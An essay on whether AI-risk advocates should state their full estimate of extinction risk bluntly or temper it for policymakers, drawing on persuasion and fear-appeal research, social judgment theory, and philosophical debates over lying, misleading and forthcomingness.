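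When MIRI published its strategy in 2024, one reader objected that communications experts already know that audiences discount political talk, and still advise care. Experts may not deserve that much deference. Broockman, Kalla and colleagues (2024), in *Political practitioners poorly predict which messages persuade the public*, tested 172 messages on 21 political issues in a large survey experiment, then asked 1,524 political professionals to predict how well each message had worked. The professionals did barely better than chance, even those with long experience or expertise in the issue. Yale University's *Political pros no better than public in predicting which messages persuade* (2024) adds that 91% of them reported working directly on messaging. The professionals had a far easier task than the advocate with the three-year plan, because they only had to predict a message's immediate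 effect on the people who read it.

Other forecasters have done somewhat better. In *Politicizing mask-wearing*, 1,034 academics, practitioners and laypeople predicted the effects of seven messages that encouraged Americans to wear masks. Their forecasts correlated with the results, and the academics and practitioners were more accurate than the laypeople, but every group overestimated the effects. So experts sometimes have some idea which messages work. Neither study was about AI or tested whether anyone can predict how the Overton window will move.

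Manheim allows that choosing what to say first and what to leave for later can work when the audience is well defined, few steps separate the speech from its result, an institution backs the speaker, and feedback comes quickly. Lawyers who bring cases in a deliberate order are one example. Political advertising shows the value of feedback. Hewitt et al. (2024) analysed 617 advertisements that 51 campaigns had tested on more than 500,000 people. It was hard to predict which would persuade, but experiments helped the campaigns find out.

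These exceptions cover a good deal of what cautious advocates do. Someone who briefs the same dozen Senate staff every month knows her audience and sees their reaction within the hour. She can judge that they will stop taking her calls without predicting public opinion in 2029. Manheim himself thinks advocates can reasonably keep some views from policymakers, provided they don't lie and are willing to say that they won't discuss the subject. Soares, by contrast, thinks people in Washington are especially cowardly. Manheim's argument therefore supports Soares on books, op-eds and public talks, but much less on private meetings.

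The difficulty of predicting how the public will react also counts against being blunt for the sake of the effects. MIRI's plan to "shatter" the Overton window depends on such a prediction, as did Soares's hope that his book might have politicians and journalists taking extinction seriously by the end of 2025. A blunt advocate can explain away failure as easily as a cautious one, by saying that too few people have been blunt so far. If nobody can foresee the distant effects of either approach, those effects are no reason to prefer candor. Manheim prefers it partly because a speaker who says what she thinks can learn from the replies.

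### Objections a speaker can use

If an advocate says there is a 30% chance of AI killing everyone within twenty years, some people will tell her that the number is too high or that twenty years is too soon, and she can ask them why. If she says only that AI "poses serious challenges", most people will agree, and she won't know what they have agreed to. Manheim thinks that plain claims show a speaker which objections keep coming up, which parts of her view are wrong, and who was only nodding along. *Why we should talk specifically amid uncertainty* (2026) makes a similar argument about policy, that because each advocate stays vague to avoid criticism, the whole movement avoids proposing anything specific enough to act on.

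Readers raised objections of this kind to Soares's own essay. When he wrote that hardly anyone who has studied the issues thinks the danger is really small, they pointed to a researcher who, as they recalled, put it at about 1%. After Soares listed his claims by number, Shlegeris complained that the essay hadn't made clear which of them Soares was defending. Soares then explained at more length what he had wanted from SB 1047 and what he thought was moving the Overton window. Shlegeris replied that he accepted many of these points, rejected others and was unsure about the rest.

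Bensinger's post on X worked less well. Much of the response was about whether he had caricatured other people's views, and he had to restate his charge before anyone could properly assess it. A blunt claim also has to be accurate, or people will spend their time correcting it.

Both men were also writing for readers who enjoy long arguments and explain exactly where they disagree. An official who finds a warning absurd is more likely to politely avoid inviting the speaker back, and she may never learn which part he found absurd.

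## Why temper a warning?

Advocates who temper their warnings want policymakers to keep inviting them back. A senator's adviser has little time for outside experts and must answer to colleagues for the ones she brings in. An advocate may need years to earn her trust and could lose it with one claim that sounds mad. The people who urged MIRI to be more diplomatic thought of this trust as a budget of "status and credibility points".

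Anyone who thinks this way has to decide when to use the points she saves, and an emergency is one sensible choice. If an AI system does something alarming and the adviser has an afternoon to brief her senator, she will probably phone an expert she already trusts.

Politicians also have reputations to protect. Before his book came out, Soares asked many prominent people to endorse it. In *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger*, he reports that most elected officials declined to comment, and that none of the members of Congress who praised it privately would yet do so publicly. He was still encouraged, partly because five of the seven national security professionals he approached praised it strongly. But the reluctance in Congress is a problem for his argument, because a politician can agree with a blunt warning and still be afraid to repeat it. A milder version gives that politician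 something to say in public.

A friend of Soares who helped draft SB 1047 made a similar argument to him about legislation. The friend thought the bill was slightly too controversial and might have become law if it had been watered down a little more. Soares drew the opposite lesson, but he admits that the veto fits both views. The early praise for the book surprised his friend, who still pointed out that courage working in 2025 doesn't show it would have worked in 2023. An idea may need groundwork, and an advocate who raises it two years early may lose the goodwill of officials who would later have taken it calmly.

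Audiences also respond differently to the same message. Anthropocene Magazine's *The first megastudy of climate messages hints at what motivates different audiences* (2024) reports that stressing the scientific consensus on climate change raised support for climate policy by 9% in Romania and lowered it by 5% in Canada. The magazine presumably chose those two countries for the contrast, but the result should still worry anyone who gives every audience the same speech. Soares's advice to mention the Nobel laureates who share one's concern is also a kind of consensus message. But an advocate can adapt her arguments without lowering her estimate. She can talk to a general about losing control of weapons and to a parents' group about their children, and tell both that she puts the risk at 30%.

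Finally, some people will support a measure for reasons other than the risk of extinction. A senator may want to keep advanced chips out of China and care nothing about superintelligence. If an advocate keeps telling him that export controls are really meant to prevent extinction, he may start to wonder what he is supporting. PauseAI's failure to recruit opponents of AI art suggests that such allies can be hard to find, but an advocate who already has one may reasonably hesitate to put him off.

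### Two replies to Bensinger

When Bensinger accused Amodei and people around Open Philanthropy of playing down their fears, Alexander answered with examples of what they had said. Karnofsky said that he constantly tells people "this is a terrifying situation", and that if everyone thought as he does, we would probably pause AI development until developers could make a very strong case for safety. Amodei wished for five to ten more years before human-level AI. He said he couldn't slow down while geopolitical rivals were building the same technology, but was confident he could reach an understanding with Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, if America stopped selling chips to China. In his January essay, Amodei described the essay as a "possibly futile" attempt to jolt people awake.

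Alexander granted that Open Philanthropy phrases things carefully for the public, and that some of Amodei's writing on risk seems to send mixed messages. He thought Amodei was trying to convey that the danger is serious while signalling that he isn't one of "those MIRI people", so that he could reach readers whom MIRI had driven away. Alexander says he often meets people who tell him that MIRI put them off the subject, but that something he wrote in a different way made them take it seriously.

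This is the most direct testimony in the dispute that gentler writing can win people over, but the people who thank Alexander are the ones he persuaded. Readers who found him too mild and MIRI convincing would have less reason to write to him. He also thinks MIRI repels people through its framing and its poor sense of what an audience is thinking, not through its honesty. If he is right, MIRI could win those readers back by explaining itself better, without lowering its estimate of the risk.

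He also complained that, around 2010, MIRI had introduced DeepMind's founders to their funders, helped to interest Sam Altman and Elon Musk in AI, and built up excitement about superintelligence in Silicon Valley. MIRI did warn that superintelligence would destroy the world, but he thought a more strategic organisation might have foreseen that investors would pay less attention to the warning. Shlegeris thought this criticism was quite unfair. Even if it is right, it is an argument for saying less about how powerful AI will be rather than for softening the warning, because a milder warning would have made investors even keener.

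Shlegeris thought both men were confused. He answered Bensinger by defending the people who had worked on misaligned AI at Open Philanthropy around 2022, including Karnofsky, Ajeya Cotra and Joe Carlsmith. He said they had begun thinking about the dangers of superintelligence many years earlier, and he had never felt pressure from them to play down his own concerns. He had taken part in many discussions about whether MIRI should have more or less influence. He thought the main argument for less was that MIRI holds mistaken beliefs about the risk, which lead it to make unpersuasive arguments and bad recommendations. He did not consider its openness about a high risk to be a mistake.

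Another participant objected that Shlegeris was defending the wrong people, since hardly any of them still worked for the funder. The participant thought Bensinger's description was somewhat of a caricature but fitted Anthropic's leaders and probably the current heads of Coefficient Giving and the Centre for Effective Altruism. But Bensinger's complaint was partly about the past, so the earlier staff were still relevant.

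Shlegeris disagreed with Alexander, doubting that MIRI had driven many people away. He said that Amodei's core audience has never heard of MIRI, and that Amodei struggles to convince people because many of them, before hearing any arguments, find it implausible that AI could cause a catastrophe within a few years. Alexander largely accepted the criticism and also narrowed his complaint that MIRI was sabotaging everyone else's strategies. But he maintained that the popular stereotype of a "doomer" comes partly from how people at MIRI and PauseAI actually behave, and that Amodei understandably wants to distance himself from it.

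He also explained why he would rather not alienate Amodei, even though he basically agreed that Amodei puts the risk of an AI takeover indefensibly low. He wrote that Amodei understands that even a low chance of extinction is very bad, and is somewhat willing to cooperate with people who are more worried. Amodei might become a full ally if events prove those people right, or a real enemy if those people turn on him first.

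Neither Alexander nor Shlegeris said how many people MIRI had put off. But if Shlegeris is right that the claim itself sounds implausible, politeness will have a limited effect, and an advocate needs to know how people react to claims far from what they already believe.

### The latitude of acceptance

The psychologist Muzafer Sherif and his colleagues developed social judgment theory, which holds that people judge a claim by comparing it with what they already think. Each person has a latitude of acceptance, the range of claims around their own view that they are willing to consider. Further out is a latitude of rejection, and between the two is a zone where the person has no strong feelings. First Look's *Social Judgment Theory*, a summary for students, explains that a claim further from the listener's view changes it more, as long as the claim stays within the latitude of acceptance. A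 claim beyond that range may push the listener the other way. People who feel that an issue is part of who they are usually reject a wider range of claims, so an engineer who has spent ten years building AI may be harder to persuade than a senator who has never thought about it.

Suppose an official puts the risk of extinction at 2% and would consider anything up to 15%. According to the theory, an advocate who says 50% will not persuade him, and one who says 3% will hardly change his view. She should give the highest estimate he will still consider. If that shifts his view, the range he will consider should shift with it, so she can give a higher estimate next time. This is the best psychological argument for groundwork.

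The evidence for the theory is mixed. *The Effect of Disconfirmation and Discrepancy on Attitude Change* (Nemecek, 1985) reviews several early experiments. In 1957, Hovland, Harvey and Sherif found that people changed their opinions most when a message differed moderately from their own view, and very little when it differed slightly or a great deal. But in 1960, Zimbardo led students to believe that a close friend disagreed with them, and the students changed their opinions most when the disagreement seemed largest.

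Elliot Aronson, Judith Turner and Merrill Carlsmith suggested in 1963 that the difference came from how much people trusted the source. A reader who finds a claim outlandish and can't argue back can either change his mind or decide that the author is a fool, which is harder if he respects the author. In their experiments, a moderately credible source was most persuasive when its opinion differed moderately from the reader's. A highly credible source became more persuasive as the difference went from slight to moderate, and did not become significantly less persuasive when the difference was extreme.

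Stephen Bochner and Chester Insko suspected that nobody had yet tested a claim extreme enough to make a credible source lose influence. In 1966 they had sources recommend various amounts of sleep, from eight hours a night down to none. They expected both the moderately and the highly credible source to lose influence at the lowest amounts, but the results did not clearly confirm this for the highly credible source. People generally changed their opinions more as it recommended less sleep, and the statistical test supported a straight line rather than a curve. People changed their opinions much less when it recommended no sleep, but that drop was apparently not statistically significant. From this and the earlier work, Nemecek concludes that a moderately credible source loses its effect at a less extreme claim than a highly credible one does.

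If the same holds for AI, how blunt an advocate can safely be depends on who she is. A junior analyst who tells a committee that everyone will probably die takes a much bigger risk than Geoffrey Hinton would. Hinton can probably be blunter than almost anyone, yet he publicly gives a lower figure for the risk than his own estimate, out of respect for other people's opinions.

Persuasion also depends on what listeners think a speaker has to gain. In another 1966 experiment that Nemecek describes, Elaine Walster, Aronson and Darcy Abrahams had a convicted mobster and a prosecutor argue for giving law enforcement either more power or less. People found each man more credible and more persuasive when he argued against his own interest. The mobster who wanted stronger law enforcement did at least as well as the prosecutor. An AI company's researcher who says the technology may kill everyone might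 benefit in the same way, unless listeners suspect the company of advertising how powerful its products are. MIRI is less likely to benefit, because people already expect it to give this warning. An advocate known for moderation might also gain from surprise when she does sound alarmed, but Wendy Wood and Alice Eagly found that statements wildly out of character were somewhat less persuasive. They suggested that people doubt whether the speaker really made them.

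Extreme claims are usually also unexpected, so Nemecek tested whether surprise alone explained their effect. Among 183 students at a small college, the distance between the message and the student's own view still made a difference when he held surprise constant. Students have less at stake in the experiment than a lawmaker does in a career, so the general pattern is more useful to an advocate than any particular threshold.

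### Does more fear help?

Blunt warnings about extinction are frightening as well as hard to believe, and some people worry that a frightened audience will stop listening. *Appealing to Fear* (Tannenbaum, Hepler and colleagues, 2015) combined experiments on 248 samples, 27,372 people in all, to see whether frightening messages work. On average, these messages shifted attitudes, intentions and behaviour by 0.29 standard deviations compared with a milder message or none. This means that about 61% of the people who saw the frightening message would score above the average for those who did not. It found no circumstances in which fear reliably backfired.

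Tannenbaum and colleagues also compared high fear with moderate fear, using 21 samples in which experimenters had tested at least three levels of fear. The difference was negligible, at −0.05 standard deviations. They concluded that making a moderately frightening message more frightening adds nothing but does no harm. But their margin of error runs from −0.34 to 0.24, so a modest effect in either direction is still possible. They also found no significant difference between messages that mentioned death and messages that didn't, in any comparison.

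This research therefore gives little support to an advocate who tempers her warning only to avoid scaring people. But these experiments mostly varied how frightening a danger sounded, and most of the dangers were familiar. Smokers generally know that smoking kills, whereas an official who hears that AI will kill everyone may feel no fear because he doesn't believe it.

What a message says about the remedy seems to matter more than added fear. In the 2015 analysis, frightening messages had an average effect of 0.43 when they assured people that they could do something useful about the danger, and 0.21 when they did not. *Self- and Response Efficacy Information in Fear Appeals* (Bigsby and Albarracín, 2022) analysed 158 comparisons and found an overall effect of 0.31. Messages did better if they said that the recommended action works (0.35, against 0.18 for messages that left this out), but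 telling people that they were capable of taking the action made no clear difference. *Threatening communication* (Peters, Ruiter and Kok, 2013) used much stricter criteria and included only six studies, all of which measured actual behaviour. In those studies, a threat changed behaviour only when people also had good reason to think they could deal with it.

Bourgon admitted that MIRI's policy work would probably fail, but a reader who believes both the warning and this forecast has little reason to act. An advocate of a worldwide halt can truthfully say that it would remove the danger for as long as it held, which nobody can say of an annual safety report. So this research gives some support to Soares's view that a grave warning needs a remedy to match. The comparison is loose, though, because people in these studies could usually get the vaccine or put on the seat belt themselves, and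 no listener can halt AI alone.

About 80% of the messages that Bigsby and Albarracín analysed were about health. In the 11 comparisons on environmental or social problems, which seem closer to AI, the average effect was only 0.06. An advocate who hopes to frighten the public into demanding a treaty will probably have a smaller effect than the overall averages.

### A worked example

Both sides can agree that listeners have a latitude of acceptance and still disagree about what to say, because a bold claim that usually fails may move listeners more, on average, than a mild one that usually succeeds. In an invented example, an advocate believes the risk of extinction is 50%, and the official she is talking to puts it at 2%. She can tell him 50% or temper it to 10%. If he doesn't take her seriously, he stays at 2%.

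| | Blunt: "50%" | Tempered: "10%" |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that he takes her seriously | 0.2 | 0.7 |
| His new credence if he does | 20% | 6% |
| Rise if he does | 18 points | 4 points |
| Expected rise | 0.2 × 18 = 3.6 points | 0.7 × 4 = 2.8 points |

The blunt figure does better, even though he dismisses it four times out of five. If *p* is the chance that he takes 50% seriously, the break-even point is where 18*p* = 2.8, so bluntness does better only if *p* is above about 16%.

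That threshold rises if a failed warning does damage. Suppose a listener who dismisses the advocate also dismisses the whole subject and lowers their estimate of the risk from 2% to zero, whichever figure she gave. The blunt warning is then worth 0.2 × 18 − 0.8 × 2 = 2.0 points and the tempered one 0.7 × 4 − 0.3 × 2 = 2.2, so tempering is slightly better. The break-even chance rises to 21%.

Averages also don't show how concern is distributed among officials. If she speaks to a hundred such officials, the blunt warning leaves about 20 of them at 20% and the rest at 2%, while the tempered one leaves about 70 at 6%. An advocate who needs one determined senator to write a bill may prefer the blunt warning, while one who needs a majority not to dismiss the bill may prefer the tempered one.

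The listener might not find 10% easier to take seriously. In the discussion below *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger*, a commenter warned that people have learned to ignore anyone who asks them to worry about a small chance of a huge disaster. Judging by comments on Substack, the commenter thought that many sceptics see this appeal as effective altruists' whole argument for AI safety and regard it as a trick. Only experiments with real messages about AI could show which figure people are more willing to consider.

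To account for the advocate's standing, suppose she may get a second meeting with the same official, where she will say 50% whatever she said before. He again has a one-in-five chance of taking it seriously and moving to 20%, unless he is already there. If she tempers her first warning and he always sees her again, the expected rise over both meetings is 3.6 + 0.8 × 2.8, or about 5.8 points. If she is blunt and he always sees her again, it is 3.6 + 0.8 × 3.6, or about 6.5. But if he refuses to see her again after dismissing a blunt warning, the expected rise is only 3.6. Being blunt from the start is better only if an official who dismissed her will still give her another meeting more than about 78% of the time (2.8 ÷ 3.6).

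MIRI is betting that its reputation for straight talk will last longer than the harm from any lost invitations. An advocate who tempers her first warning also risks her reputation. An official who hears her put the risk at 10% in the spring and 50% in the autumn may ask which figure she believed in the spring.

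## Is tempering a warning dishonest?

If she believed 50% all along, she lied in the spring. But advocates who temper a warning rarely state a number they don't believe. More often they leave something out, or say something true that sounds milder than what they think. In *Lying is Cowardice, not Strategy* (2023), Connor Leahy and Gabriel Alfour argued that this is lying too.

Leahy and Alfour, who co-founded the AI company Conjecture, had discussed a halt to AI development with safety researchers, investors and politicians. They kept meeting people who reasoned in four steps:

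1. Stopping progress towards artificial general intelligence (AGI) would be wonderful, but it won't happen.
2. So I will argue for something achievable, even if it falls short.
3. If I voice a belief or back a proposal from outside the Overton window, people will stop listening to me about the achievable thing.
4. So I will choose my words tactically, though I won't say anything plainly untrue.

Leahy and Alfour replied that hiding one's beliefs "in ways that predictably leads people to believe false things" is lying, whatever the speaker intends. Their main example was the responsible scaling policy, in which a company promises to add safeguards, or to stop, as its models become more capable. They said many safety researchers praised these policies loudly while privately believing that a saner world would halt AGI progress at once. As a result, they said, people kept telling them that hardly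 anyone in AI safety shared their view, and AI companies used the researchers' words to argue against them. They called the researchers' concealment "lying for personal gain" because its purpose was to gain influence. They singled out Paul Christiano, whom they associated with the policies, as "the loudest silence".

They admitted that the first people to speak plainly would suffer for it. They wanted funders, laboratory leaders and senior researchers to speak up together, because each person who keeps quiet makes it harder for the next to be candid.

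### The replies

Christiano answered that he had never hidden his views. He said he often pointed out that building AI later and more slowly would lower the risk, usually adding that this would be costly and politically hard, and would probably need clearer evidence of danger. His estimate was public, and that month ControlAI, whose director also worked at Conjecture, had a truck circling Parliament Square in London with a video of Christiano giving a 50% chance of doom.

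Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher friendly with many of the people Leahy and Alfour attacked, thought the two were wrong about what those people believed. His own rough p(doom) was 35%, but he thought good scaling policies, if a regulator enforced them, could bring the risk below 5%, partly by stopping development when that looked necessary. Someone who thinks this can praise the policies without hiding anything. He also thought "pause" was too vague to describe the belief people were supposedly concealing. A halt to large training runs might achieve little if chips and algorithms kept improving, and a halt to chip production would be extremely difficult to arrange. But he agreed that people, and AI companies above all, should say clearly how large they think the risk is.

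Evan Hubinger distinguished two beliefs that the essay had treated as one. He was happy to say on the record that he would press a magic button to stop AGI progress for fifty years. But he didn't think governments should enact a generic pause, and he saw no reason to say they should. A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum's copy of the essay similarly argued that someone who wants a minimum wage of $20 an hour can campaign for $15 because it might pass, and that this is dishonest only if they conceal that they would prefer $20.

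Eric Neyman, who worked with Christiano, objected to the word "lying". He said most people wouldn't apply it to the behaviour in the essay, and that it made that behaviour sound worse than it was. He also thought nobody should accuse others of bad faith without strong evidence, because once you treat a person's words as calculated moves, you can no longer learn anything from them. Another commenter, Joe Collman, applied the essay's own test to the phrase "lying for personal gain". He said the phrase predictably leads people to believe something false, because readers will picture greed when many of the accused want influence to prevent a catastrophe.

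Alfour later explained that by a lie he meant anything, including omission and misdirection, that predictably leaves people more wrong about the world or about what the speaker believes. One critic had told him that omissions can't be lies, because otherwise courts wouldn't need to make witnesses swear to tell "the whole truth" as well as the truth. Alfour thought this was the worst reply he received. He accepted that some lies are justified, such as a lie to a murderer who asks where your friend is, and that people can lie by accident. He thought even a sincere person can lie regularly by repeating the convenient arguments of a group they belong to.

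The definition is consistent, but it weakens the charge of cowardice in the essay's title. If people can lie by accident and in good faith, showing that someone lied doesn't show that they were cowardly.

### Three standards

Much of this quarrel is about what "dishonest" means, which depends on what a listener is entitled to expect. A speaker is truthful if she says nothing she believes to be false. She avoids misleading people if she causes no false belief that she can foresee. She is forthcoming if she volunteers what the listener would want to know. The tactical speakers in the four steps promise only to be truthful. Leahy and Alfour want them also to avoid misleading people and, on a subject as grave as extinction, to be forthcoming.

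Philosophers disagree about how much better it is to mislead someone with a true statement than to lie. In a standard example, a dying woman asks her doctor whether her son is well. The doctor saw him yesterday, in good health, but knows that he has since been killed. The doctor can say "He's fine", which is a lie, or "I saw him yesterday and he was fine", which is true. Many people think the second answer is better. Jennifer Saul (2012), in *Just go ahead and lie*, argues that it isn't, except in some very special contexts. Barber (2019), in *Lying, Misleading, and Dishonesty*, sets out her reasoning. If the two answers differ morally, they must differ in outcome, motive or method. The outcome and motive are the same, and the methods differ only in wording. Saul does think that lying under oath can be worse than misleading under oath.

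In *What's the Good of Language?*, Berstler defends the more common view that lying is worse than misleading. On this view, language works because people keep to a convention of truthfulness, and a liar takes unfair advantage of everyone who keeps to it, while someone who only misleads does not. *Better Lie!* argues that misleading is usually worse than lying, because the listener must trust the speaker enough to work out an unstated meaning.

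If Saul is right, an advocate who deliberately misleads an official into thinking she puts the risk at 2% is no better morally for keeping each sentence true. But Saul compares lying with deliberate deception, and many advocates who temper their warnings don't want anyone to underestimate the risk. They would be delighted if the official worked it out himself, but they foresee that he won't. Leahy and Alfour say intentions make no difference here. Saul's argument can't support that claim, because she compares lying and misleading done from the same motive.

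Barber suggests a category that is broader than lying but narrower than deception. A speaker is dishonest, in his sense, if she expresses something she knows to be untrue, whether or not she says it outright. One of his examples is a professor who wants to push a brilliant student out of academia and writes a reference praising only her English and her attendance. Every word is true, but any reader will conclude that the student is no good. Kant imagined leaving packed luggage outside his door so that the neighbours would think he was going on a journey, which deceives them without telling them anything. If an official asks an advocate what worries her most and she answers "bioweapons" while thinking "extinction", she is doing what the professor did. If she never raises the subject, she is closer to Kant's example.

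Nobody can be forthcoming about everything. Daniel Filan, commenting on Leahy and Alfour, pointed out that people who meet him briefly will wrongly assume he doesn't take iron supplements. He surely hasn't wronged them. What listeners would want to know depends on how much it matters to them and what they came to hear. Moore (2018) recalls a 1961 survey, shocking today, in which about 90% of doctors said they would choose not to tell patients that they had cancer. Some feared, without good evidence, that patients would kill themselves. Moore argues that experts often don't trust lay people. Advocates who assume that an official can't cope with the word "extinction" may be making the same mistake, and unlike the doctors, they are also protecting their own standing.

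### May an expert say what works?

In *Epistemic trust and the ethics of science communication*, the philosopher Stephen John uses climate science to argue that scientists have no basic obligation to be sincere, honest, open or transparent. In his view, a spokesperson for the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change who privately disagrees with one of its conclusions should still report it, and a scientist who believes something on the strength of unreviewed evidence should keep it to herself. John also thinks that policymakers may treat an honest admission of uncertainty as a sign of incompetence or an excuse to do nothing. If so, a forecast that sounds more precise than it should may do more to lead them to the truth. Figdor (2023), in *Science Journalism and Epistemic Virtues in Science Communication*, summarises these arguments and disputes them.

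An employee who presents her think tank's position to a committee can use the first argument, as long as she makes clear whose position it is. Most advocates who temper their warnings can't use the last argument. John excuses a less than honest claim when it leads people towards the truth, but someone who believes the risk is 50% and hints at 2% leads them away from what she thinks is true. His argument would more readily excuse an advocate who sounds certain of doom because doubt would slow everyone down. He would replace sincerity with a rule against "wishful speaking". The name suggests letting one's hopes for the audience decide what one asserts, and an advocate could break that rule by exaggerating or by understating.

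Other philosophers think John asks too little. Kelsall rejects his position in *The trust-based communicative obligations of expert authorities*, and *Epistemic Trust in Scientific Experts* explains why trust creates duties. Experts who tell and advise people invite them to rely on what they say, and the people who accept cannot check it. An advocate who asks for a meeting with a senator's adviser makes this kind of invitation. She could decline to discuss extinction, but after building trust for years, she can hardly say that she owed the adviser only accurate statements.

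### Five things to tell an official

Suppose an advocate thinks there is a 50% chance that AI kills everyone within thirty years. She has half an hour to brief an official on the dangers of AI. Here are five things she might say about extinction.

| What she says | Truthful? | Avoids misleading? | Forthcoming? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing. She talks about job losses. | Yes | No. He will assume she has no graver worry. | No |
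| "AI could help terrorists make a biological weapon." | Yes | No, for the same reason | No |
| "Even if the chance of extinction is very small, it deserves attention." | Yes | No. He will think she believes it is small. | Partly |
| "I think there's about a 50% chance that AI kills everyone within thirty years. Many experts put it far lower." | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| "This is your most likely cause of death." | Depends on his age | Probably not | Partly |

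The verdicts on the first two depend on the occasion. If he had asked about chatbots in schools, she could leave out extinction without misleading him, and at a hearing on biological weapons the sentence about terrorists would give him the information he wanted. Eli Tyre, who had interviewed people in AI policy about their work, thought many of them did leave out important beliefs that would sound too extreme. His central example was the bioweapons argument. He guessed that most people who use it do think the danger is real, and he didn't go so far as to call the omission a lie. He would call it one if somebody asked them directly about an AI takeover and their answer implied a lower risk than they believed in.

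Other commenters on Leahy and Alfour's essay tested this on a real case. At a Senate hearing, Senator Gary Peters asked three witnesses about "apocalyptic" risks from AI and when they might arise. Two more or less said there was no need to think about such things. The third, Jason Matheny, then head of the RAND Corporation, a policy research institute, said he didn't know. One reader thought this might count as a lie by Tyre's standard. Another thought Matheny was answering the part about timing. A third reader, Ben Pace, went back to the recording and decided that Matheny had avoided the question, which he called hiding rather than lying. None of them could say what Matheny believed, so they couldn't tell whether he had hidden anything.

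Tyre drafted the answer he would have liked to hear. It was roughly that forecasting is very hard, but that to someone who has followed the subject for years, the catastrophic concerns look credible and extinction does not seem outlandish. A witness who believed this could say it without giving a number or sounding mad. An advocate who puts the risk at 50% would still need to add that she thinks the danger is large.

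"This is your most likely cause of death" is a bolder claim, and whether it is true depends on the official's age. Suppose heart disease is the most common cause of death other than AI and kills 20% of the people AI doesn't kill. If the official is 45, she thinks he has nearly a 50% chance of dying from AI and about a 10% chance (0.5 × 20%) of dying from heart disease, so the claim is true. If he is 75 and she thinks there is only a 10% chance that AI kills everyone in the years he has left, his chance of dying from heart disease is 18% (0.9 × 20%), so the claim is false.

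Telling a young official that AI is the most likely cause of their death can mislead even when it is true. AI becomes the most likely cause once its probability *p* exceeds (1 − *p*) × 20%, which happens at about 17%. Someone who puts the risk at 20% could therefore say this, and the official would probably assume a much higher estimate. Soares's version began with "I think", which at least shows that it is one person's opinion.

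A rule against causing false beliefs can be impossible to follow. The official who started at 2% in the earlier example might hear a tempered "10%" and move to 6%. He is then closer to what the advocate thinks is the truth about AI, but wrong about what she thinks. If she had said 50%, he might have decided that only cranks worry about extinction, and ended up further from the truth about AI. Alfour's definition of lying counts both kinds of error, so with some listeners she can't avoid lying. It seems fairer to hold her responsible for what he would believe if he took her at her word. By that test, she would mislead him by saying 10% but not by saying 50%, even if saying 50% does less good.

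### When bluntness misleads

A blunt advocate who says only "AI will probably kill everyone" may be reporting her view exactly. But if she is a scientist, an official who hears this will tend to assume that scientists in general agree. When The Conversation asked five experts whether AI poses an existential risk, three said no. Five people are too few to represent a field, but the official would surely want to know that experts who disagree are easy to find. The advocate may worry that telling him about them will make him trust her less. *Lying increases trust in science* argues that openness about bad news does lower trust in scientists, because the public has an idealised picture of science, and recommends correcting that picture.

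People on both sides have quoted Hinton selectively. In its list of expert opinions, If Anyone Builds It gives only his figure of more than 50%, though it labels this a personal estimate. Axios's September 2026 report gave only the 10% to 20% figure. Both versions would pass as truthful, but each omits a number that readers would want.

People who quote Hinton also tend to drop his caveats. TechSpot quotes him as saying that there is a 10% to 20% chance "that these things will take over, but that's just a wild guess". The Conversation reported the same range as the chance of human extinction within three decades, and left out that it was a guess. An advocate who repeats that version makes Hinton sound surer than he was, and he may not have meant extinction.

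Leaving out a condition also misleads readers. An advocate who shortens the title of Yudkowsky and Soares's book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, to "everyone dies" turns a conditional warning into an unconditional prediction of extinction.

An advocate has little reason to exaggerate the risk. *If Anyone Builds It* argues that even a 5% chance of killing everybody would be far more than enough to justify shutting down the whole field of AI. If she accepts this, she can admit that she might be badly wrong, and that many experts disagree with her, without weakening her case for a halt.

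### Which number is her "full credence"?

Advocates of blunt candor tell people to state their full credence, but a careful person, like Muehlhauser, may have both an independent impression and an all-things-considered view that takes other people's opinions into account. According to the EA Forum's *Independent impression*, several writers came up with this distinction separately around 2017. One of them, Gregory Lewis, distinguished "credence by my lights" from "credence all things considered".

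An advocate's own reading of the arguments can differ widely from her all-things-considered credence. Suppose the arguments lead her to put the risk at 90%, but a colleague whose judgement she trusts as much as her own puts it at 10%. If she gives both views equal weight, her all-things-considered credence is 50%. If three such colleagues say 10%, the average falls to 30%, or to 25% if she instead takes the geometric mean of the odds, which are 9 to 1 in favour of doom for her and 1 to 9 for each colleague. The result therefore depends on whom she counts and how she combines their estimates, and an advocate whose friends are all pessimists will hardly have to adjust hers.

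If honesty means reporting what she would act on, she should say 50%. But an official who hears only that will think she finds the arguments evenly balanced, when she finds them nearly conclusive and has lowered her estimate in deference to a colleague who doesn't. If he then asks that colleague, who has averaged the same two estimates, he will hear 50% again and think the two experts agree, even though their own estimates are 80 points apart.

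There is also a case for saying 90%. In *Philosophy Without Belief*, Barnett proposes that philosophers can sincerely defend controversial views that they know equally able colleagues reject, if they reach those views by "insulated" reasoning, which sets the disagreement aside. This probably misleads nobody in a philosophy seminar. But an official who has to vote on a bill will take 90% as advice, even though the advocate herself wouldn't bet at those odds.

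A listener with only one adviser needs the risk figure she would act on. If he is consulting a dozen people, he is better off with each one's independent impression, because he can then average them himself without counting the same opinions several times.

She usually won't know which he is doing, so she should give both numbers: "The arguments alone would put me at 90%, but people I respect say 10%, so overall I'm at about 50%." This takes ten seconds and tells him that experts disagree, which most blunt warnings leave out. It also partly answers Bensinger's charge that people turn modest when a lower number suits them, since anyone can see how far she has moved and ask whose opinions moved her.

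Giving both numbers works less well in public. Hinton gave both of his in one answer, and people have since quoted one or the other. An advocate who expects a journalist to print only one should probably offer the 50%, because readers who act on it will at least be using the same odds she uses.

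## Can listeners correct for shaded warnings?

Shading a figure means stating it higher or lower than one believes it to be. Tempering is shading downward, and exaggeration is shading upward. Whether or not shading is wrong, it does less harm if listeners can undo it. An official who knows that an advocate always halves her estimates can double them. To make such corrections, listeners need to know who shades, in which direction and by how much.

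### One phrase, three beliefs

Suppose three experts put the risk of extinction at 5%, 25% and 90%, and each tells an official that AI poses "a serious risk". If the official knows that experts hold these three views and thinks each equally likely, he will infer 40%, the average. This is 35 points above the lowest estimate, 15 points above the middle one and 50 points below the highest. He can't tell whether an expert who uses the phrase wants more research or expects extinction.

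The official will underestimate the most worried expert's estimate by even more if people with mild concerns favour the same phrase. If he thinks that of every ten people who say "a serious risk", eight mean 5%, one means 25% and one means 90%, he will infer a risk of 15.5%, even when the speaker means 90%.

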